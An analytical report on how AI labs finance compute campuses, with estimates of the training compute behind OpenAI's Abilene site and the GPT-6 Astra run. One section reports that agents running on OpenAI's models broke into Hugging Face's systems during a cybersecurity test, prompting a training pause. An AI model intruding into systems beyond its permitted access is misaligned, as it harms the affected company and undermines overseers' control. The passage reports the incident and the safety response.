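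Headline totals for the circular deals are a poor measure of potential losses because they include money that nobody has paid or firmly promised. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) notes that totals above $800 billion mix signed contracts with looser promises, including Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which stalled in February 2026.

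The more serious mechanism is what *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) calls "reflexive". A lab's promise to buy computing raises its supplier's value, which lets the supplier borrow and build more. Doubts about the promise reverse the process. Oracle's backlog jumped when OpenAI signed with it, and Oracle then raised $88 billion. In December 2026, a report about OpenAI's revenue pushed Oracle's borrowing costs to a record high.

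Oracle is therefore the critics' strongest evidence. Nvidia, Amazon and Abu Dhabi could probably survive a large loss on OpenAI. Oracle has less income to fall back on, a credit rating one step above junk and $260 billion of leases that have not yet begun. That is almost 40% of the $675 billion S&P counts in such leases at the five largest American cloud companies, if the two figures measure the same thing.

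Hepp expects trouble to appear gradually, through difficult refinancing, weaker fundraising and delayed projects. OpenAI could then struggle to get new campuses built long before it missed a payment on an existing one.

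## Whether several funders allow a larger training run

OpenAI's partners have so far given it one working American campus, about as large as those its rivals use. Whether their money allows a larger training run depends partly on how large a run such a campus can support, and on whether OpenAI could have had the campus without them.

### From dollars to operations

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

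operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that does useful work. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Epoch AI puts the combined peak speed of Abilene's eight buildings at 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 35%, they could do about 6.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. (10²⁷ is a thousand trillion trillion.)

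If the campus's estimated cost of $31.2 billion is spread evenly over five years, the 100-day run accounts for $1.7 billion of it. Electricity and other running costs add about $0.2 billion, based on the $0.9 billion a year that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for a one-gigawatt data centre. If the computing equipment instead loses 28% of its value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, the equipment alone loses about $1.8 billion in value during the run. Either way, the run costs around $2 billion, and the campus it needs costs more than 15 times as much.

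The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Buildings | Days | Utilisation | Operations | Share of the campus's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 35% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | $0.4 billion |
| 8 | 100 | 20% | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | $1.7 billion |
| 8 | 61 | 35% | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | $1.0 billion |
| 8 | 100 | 35% | 6.1 × 10²⁷ | $1.7 billion |
| 8 | 100 | 50% | 8.7 × 10²⁷ | $1.7 billion |
| 8 | 274 | 35% | 16.7 × 10²⁷ | $4.7 billion |

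The runs in the table last from two to nine months, the range that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes. A lab with less money can partly make up for it by training for longer. With only two buildings, it could match the 100-day run on the full campus by training for 400 days. But the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so by the time the lab finished, its model would probably be well behind those of labs with bigger clusters.

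Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶. Grok 4's training run, the largest known of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A 100-day run on all of Abilene would be 12 times as large.

That multiple mixes number formats. Chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones, so the same 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic would give about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times Grok 4's training total. Published estimates don't show which multiple is fairer, because they mix different kinds of operations. For some older models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses integer operations instead of the usual floating-point ones.

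### The run that produced Astra

Oracle's statement that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene agrees with OpenAI's account. OpenAI said the training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* and mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online, the planned total for Abilene.

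There is no known estimate of the run's total operations from either OpenAI or Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. But the dates on which the buildings opened set a ceiling on what Abilene can have contributed. Suppose every chip there had worked on Astra from the day its building opened until OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026:

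| Period | Buildings operating | Days | Operations at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September to 24 December 2025 | 1 | 89 | 0.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 24 December 2025 to 23 May 2026 | 2 | 150 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 23 May to 3 September 2026 | 4 | 103 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Total | | 342 | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |

This happens to equal 100 days on the finished campus. The real figure is almost certainly much lower, because OpenAI had to finish training the model and test it before releasing it, and 100,000 chips fill only two buildings.

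A better guess is based on those two buildings. *GPT 6*, an independent web page that tracks the model, guesses that the first phase of training ran from about January to July 2026. Two buildings would do 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days and 3.2 × 10²⁷ in the full seven months. That is three to six times Grok 4's total and would account for $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion of the hardware's cost. "More than" 100,000 may also mean that the run spread into the third and fourth buildings near the end.

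The whole cluster behind OpenAI's largest training run so far cost about $7.8 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is about 40% of everything OpenAI had raised by January 2025. OpenAI could conceivably have bought a cluster this size, but only by giving up much of its other spending. It didn't have to, because Oracle, Crusoe and the investors in the buildings financed the cluster.

### Where the rest of a lab's compute goes

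A lab also needs chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). According to Epoch AI's spending breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending is less clear. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, and press reports put its whole cloud bill at $16 billion, so research would have taken a little over half. But *Am I meant to be impressed?*, from the industry critic's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports that OpenAI spent $3.6 billion on inference at Microsoft in the third quarter of 2025 alone. That would be more than half of the $7 billion left for everything except research that year. The figures may cover different costs, or one of them may be wrong.

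More research money doesn't necessarily go into a bigger final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, yet the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The article suggests that OpenAI could have made the GPT-5 run larger but was under pressure to release a model soon. It also predicted that the next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5, which seems to have happened with Astra.

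Astra's run was still a small part of OpenAI's budget. At the price per gigawatt in Oracle's 4.5-gigawatt contract, two buildings at Abilene would cost OpenAI about $2.3 billion for seven months. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The run also used a small part of OpenAI's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the two buildings accounted for 255,000 of them, or 15%. If OpenAI's compute grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, the finished campus will again be about 15% of the total. OpenAI's total spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest run, which depends more on how much compute it can put in one place and how much it can spare from other work.

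### The case that partners raise the limit

The argument for partners is that if one with steady income signs the lease or guarantees the debt, the lab can use a cluster that it could neither buy nor borrow for itself. OpenAI tried to borrow for its own campuses in 2025 and failed.

Like lenders, electricity companies worry about losing money if a lab goes bankrupt, since they may have to build power lines for its campus. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* suggests this worry is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres.

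Anthropic's buildout is the best evidence that having several funders allows a larger training run. Its partners helped raise nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it in early 2026, when the lab's revenue was running at around $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, at least where suppliers will take on some of the risk. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for customers including OpenAI.

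It is harder to tell how much Anthropic could have borrowed without help. Broadcom guaranteed most of Anthropic's chip debt, which could reportedly cost Broadcom up to $29 billion. Investors lent $4.5 billion without that guarantee, and some would presumably have lent more if they had been first in line for repayment. The $4.5 billion is therefore probably a low estimate of what Anthropic could have borrowed for chips on its own. But even twice that would have paid for only about a quarter of the equipment.

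Partners can increase the amount of compute a lab has, but a larger training run also requires the lab to combine that compute, and Anthropic's deals with five developers did not do so. The developers are building 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for Anthropic at five sites. The smallest, Abernathy, has 168 megawatts, and the largest, Meridian Arc, has 430, about half as much as Abilene. Amazon built Anthropic a campus in Indiana that is more than twice the size of Meridian Arc, with no known outside money.

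### What a single backer can do

Amazon's campus also weakens the claim that a lab needs several funders. It passed 800 megawatts about seven months before Abilene. Applying the same formula to each campus gives the following runs:

| Campus | Who pays | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Abilene | Oracle, Crusoe, investment funds and banks | 1,019,000 | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
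| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, with leases from Valor's fund | 1,475,000 | 8.8 × 10²⁷ |

These are upper limits on what the campuses could do, and the labs may never reach them. For example, SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. But the comparison provides no evidence that having more funders leads to a larger campus.

Google is an even clearer example of a single rich backer. It owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used. Google has other uses for most of them, and its lab, Google DeepMind, probably had between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI's many partners had therefore given it roughly as much compute as DeepMind got from its one parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI a narrow lead at most, and the uncertainty is large enough that DeepMind may have been ahead.

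OpenAI, however, had no parent company willing to pay for everything, and Amazon's ability to pay for Anthropic's campus did not help it. Without a group of funders, OpenAI's cluster would have been smaller or built later.

Single backers may also be reaching the limits of what they can fund. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. The Ohio campus planned for OpenAI would cost about $304 billion with chips, more than two fifths of that total. Even with the cost spread over several years, it would be much harder for one company to fund than Abilene was. If having several funders does allow a larger training run, it will probably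 be at campuses of this size.

### All the promises rest on the same rent

Nearly all the partners' money for OpenAI's campuses depends on OpenAI's future payments, so a fifth or sixth partner does not add another source of income.

OpenAI needs a large income to rent a campus big enough for a large run. At the price in Oracle's contract, the whole Abilene campus would cost it about $16 billion a year, and a 100-day run would account for $4.4 billion of that. OpenAI has to cover the other $11.6 billion from users, investors or the value of its experiments, and then pay another $16 billion the next year. A campus ten times as large would cost about $160 billion a year at the same price, while OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026 was about $50 billion.

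Partners can therefore let a lab spend beyond its current revenue, but not for long beyond the revenue they expect it to earn. In Anthropic's case, their expectations were right. The debt for its buildout was more than five times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but about one year's revenue by May 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Anthropic might have been able to borrow much of the money by itself a few months later, in which case Broadcom and Google mainly let it start earlier.

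That start may have been very valuable, because AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a lab would have to wait more than two and a half years for the price of an equivalent cluster to halve.

### Compute that cannot join the run

OpenAI will never use much of the new capacity for its largest training run. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was so short of compute that it had cancelled Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on other products. Axios likewise found that record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A lab that is short of compute has a strong reason to use a new building to serve paying customers.

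But users also make large clusters possible. The rent for Abilene would be very hard to justify for one 100-day training run a year, and inference can fill the other 265 days. When a lab needs to train, it can use a campus built to serve customers if it is willing to move those customers elsewhere or turn some away.

Distance is a separate obstacle, and it may be smaller than it looks. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI went further and designed a 10-gigawatt run on paper:

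1. Twenty-three data centres in the eastern and midwestern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, share the work. A fibre network 4,800 kilometres long connects them.
2. They train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The sites divide each batch of 1.1 billion tokens between them, so the run needs about 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, they have 4.8 seconds for each.
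3. After each batch they exchange their corrections to the model. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With enough fibre to carry 6 million gigabits per second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time for a batch.
4. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

At 30% utilisation, this run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training. At worst, the exchanges would add five days to the 100-day run.

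Nobody is known to have done anything close to this. The design does not account for the difficulty of coordinating chips within each site, and a failed link could interrupt the whole run. Epoch AI itself expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get the power, and to spread a run across many sites only above about 10 gigawatts.

Separate campuses may become more useful even below that size as labs change how they train models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens what worked. Different sites can generate these attempts while exchanging little data. Epoch AI based its design on the older kind of training because it is harder to split between sites.

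The natural campuses for OpenAI to combine are Abilene and Shackelford County, which are only tens of kilometres apart. Oracle said on 20 November 2026 that the Shackelford campus had all its permits and that it would hand over the first cabinets of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips "in the coming weeks". Epoch AI expects the first building to operate much later, in August 2027, but installing the first cabinets is only the start of filling a building. Together, the finished campuses would have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, or 4.5 times as many as Abilene alone could perform. OpenAI is not known to have announced a training run across both campuses.

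If it does link the two campuses, they will show an advantage of having several funders, because Crusoe and Vantage can build at the same time, each with its own lenders, and Oracle can equip both. This advantage matters less for a lab that has to keep each training run on one campus.

### The run that OpenAI held back

In August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold for safety work, not for lack of money. Agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

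OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened the security and monitoring of its training systems. It kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company said the work came at "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but still had some smaller experimental runs on hold on 1 September.

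OpenAI is the only source for its reasons, and a company has a motive to present a delay as caution. But OpenAI did have the chips, since four buildings were operating at Abilene by then and Oracle was filling two more. During those weeks, more money from partners would not have brought the run forward, except perhaps by paying for faster security work.

The episode is weak evidence about the longer term because the hold lasted only weeks, while a campus takes two or more years to build. OpenAI could also hold back a run of this size only because it already had a cluster to run it on, so the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI could have afforded that cluster without Oracle.

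OpenAI's pause does show a cost of the financing, because a lab probably owes rent on a cluster whether or not it considers training safe. At Oracle's contract price, four buildings cost about $300 million for two weeks. OpenAI could use the chips for other work during its pause, and smaller-scale training did continue. But a long pause would be expensive for a lab whose partners had borrowed heavily for one giant campus, and its landlord and lenders would have their own reasons to want the pause to end.

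### A higher limit, an earlier date or more compute in total

"A larger training run" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence best supports the view that having several funders lets a lab do a large training run sooner. OpenAI's revenue has grown several times over since Oracle stepped in, so it might have reached the same scale later without partners. If training compute keeps to a trend of fivefold growth a year, a lab with two buildings would be about ten months behind rivals with eight. This is only an estimate of the possible delay, since nobody can observe what OpenAI would have built alone. Partners can also cause delays, as the joint venture did.

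Shared funding would raise the limit on training runs if it allowed a run that the lab could not have mounted even by waiting, or that no single backer would pay for. There is no clear example yet. Astra's run fits in about $7.8 billion of buildings and chips, and single companies have paid for much more. Pike County would be the first real test. If its chips matched those projected for Shackelford County, its 8 gigawatts would support about 21 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day run there would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 20 times what Abilene could do.

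OpenAI expects the last of the Ohio capacity in 2032, and by then the run might no longer be exceptional. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from the estimated size of Astra's, they will reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between late 2028 and early 2029. Partners can put up more money, but they can't easily speed up construction of the gas plant or the transmission lines.

An increase in total compute is the hardest effect to show, because one lab may gain compute that another user loses. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied labs together probably used less than half. A lab with rich partners can therefore grow by outbidding others for chips that already exist or that somebody would have bought anyway. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price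 of renting an AI chip in 2026. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from its rival, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents without adding to the world's total.

Chip supply does respond to money over time. The total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third-quarter shipments had about twice the computing power of the entire Abilene site. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic probably created some of the demand, but the figures don't distinguish it from orders that Google and others would have placed anyway.

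Labs cannot keep growing indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of it and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry, and continued fourfold growth would require global spending on AI infrastructure, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. A larger group of funders could then still decide which lab gets the biggest cluster, but could do much less to make every lab's cluster bigger.
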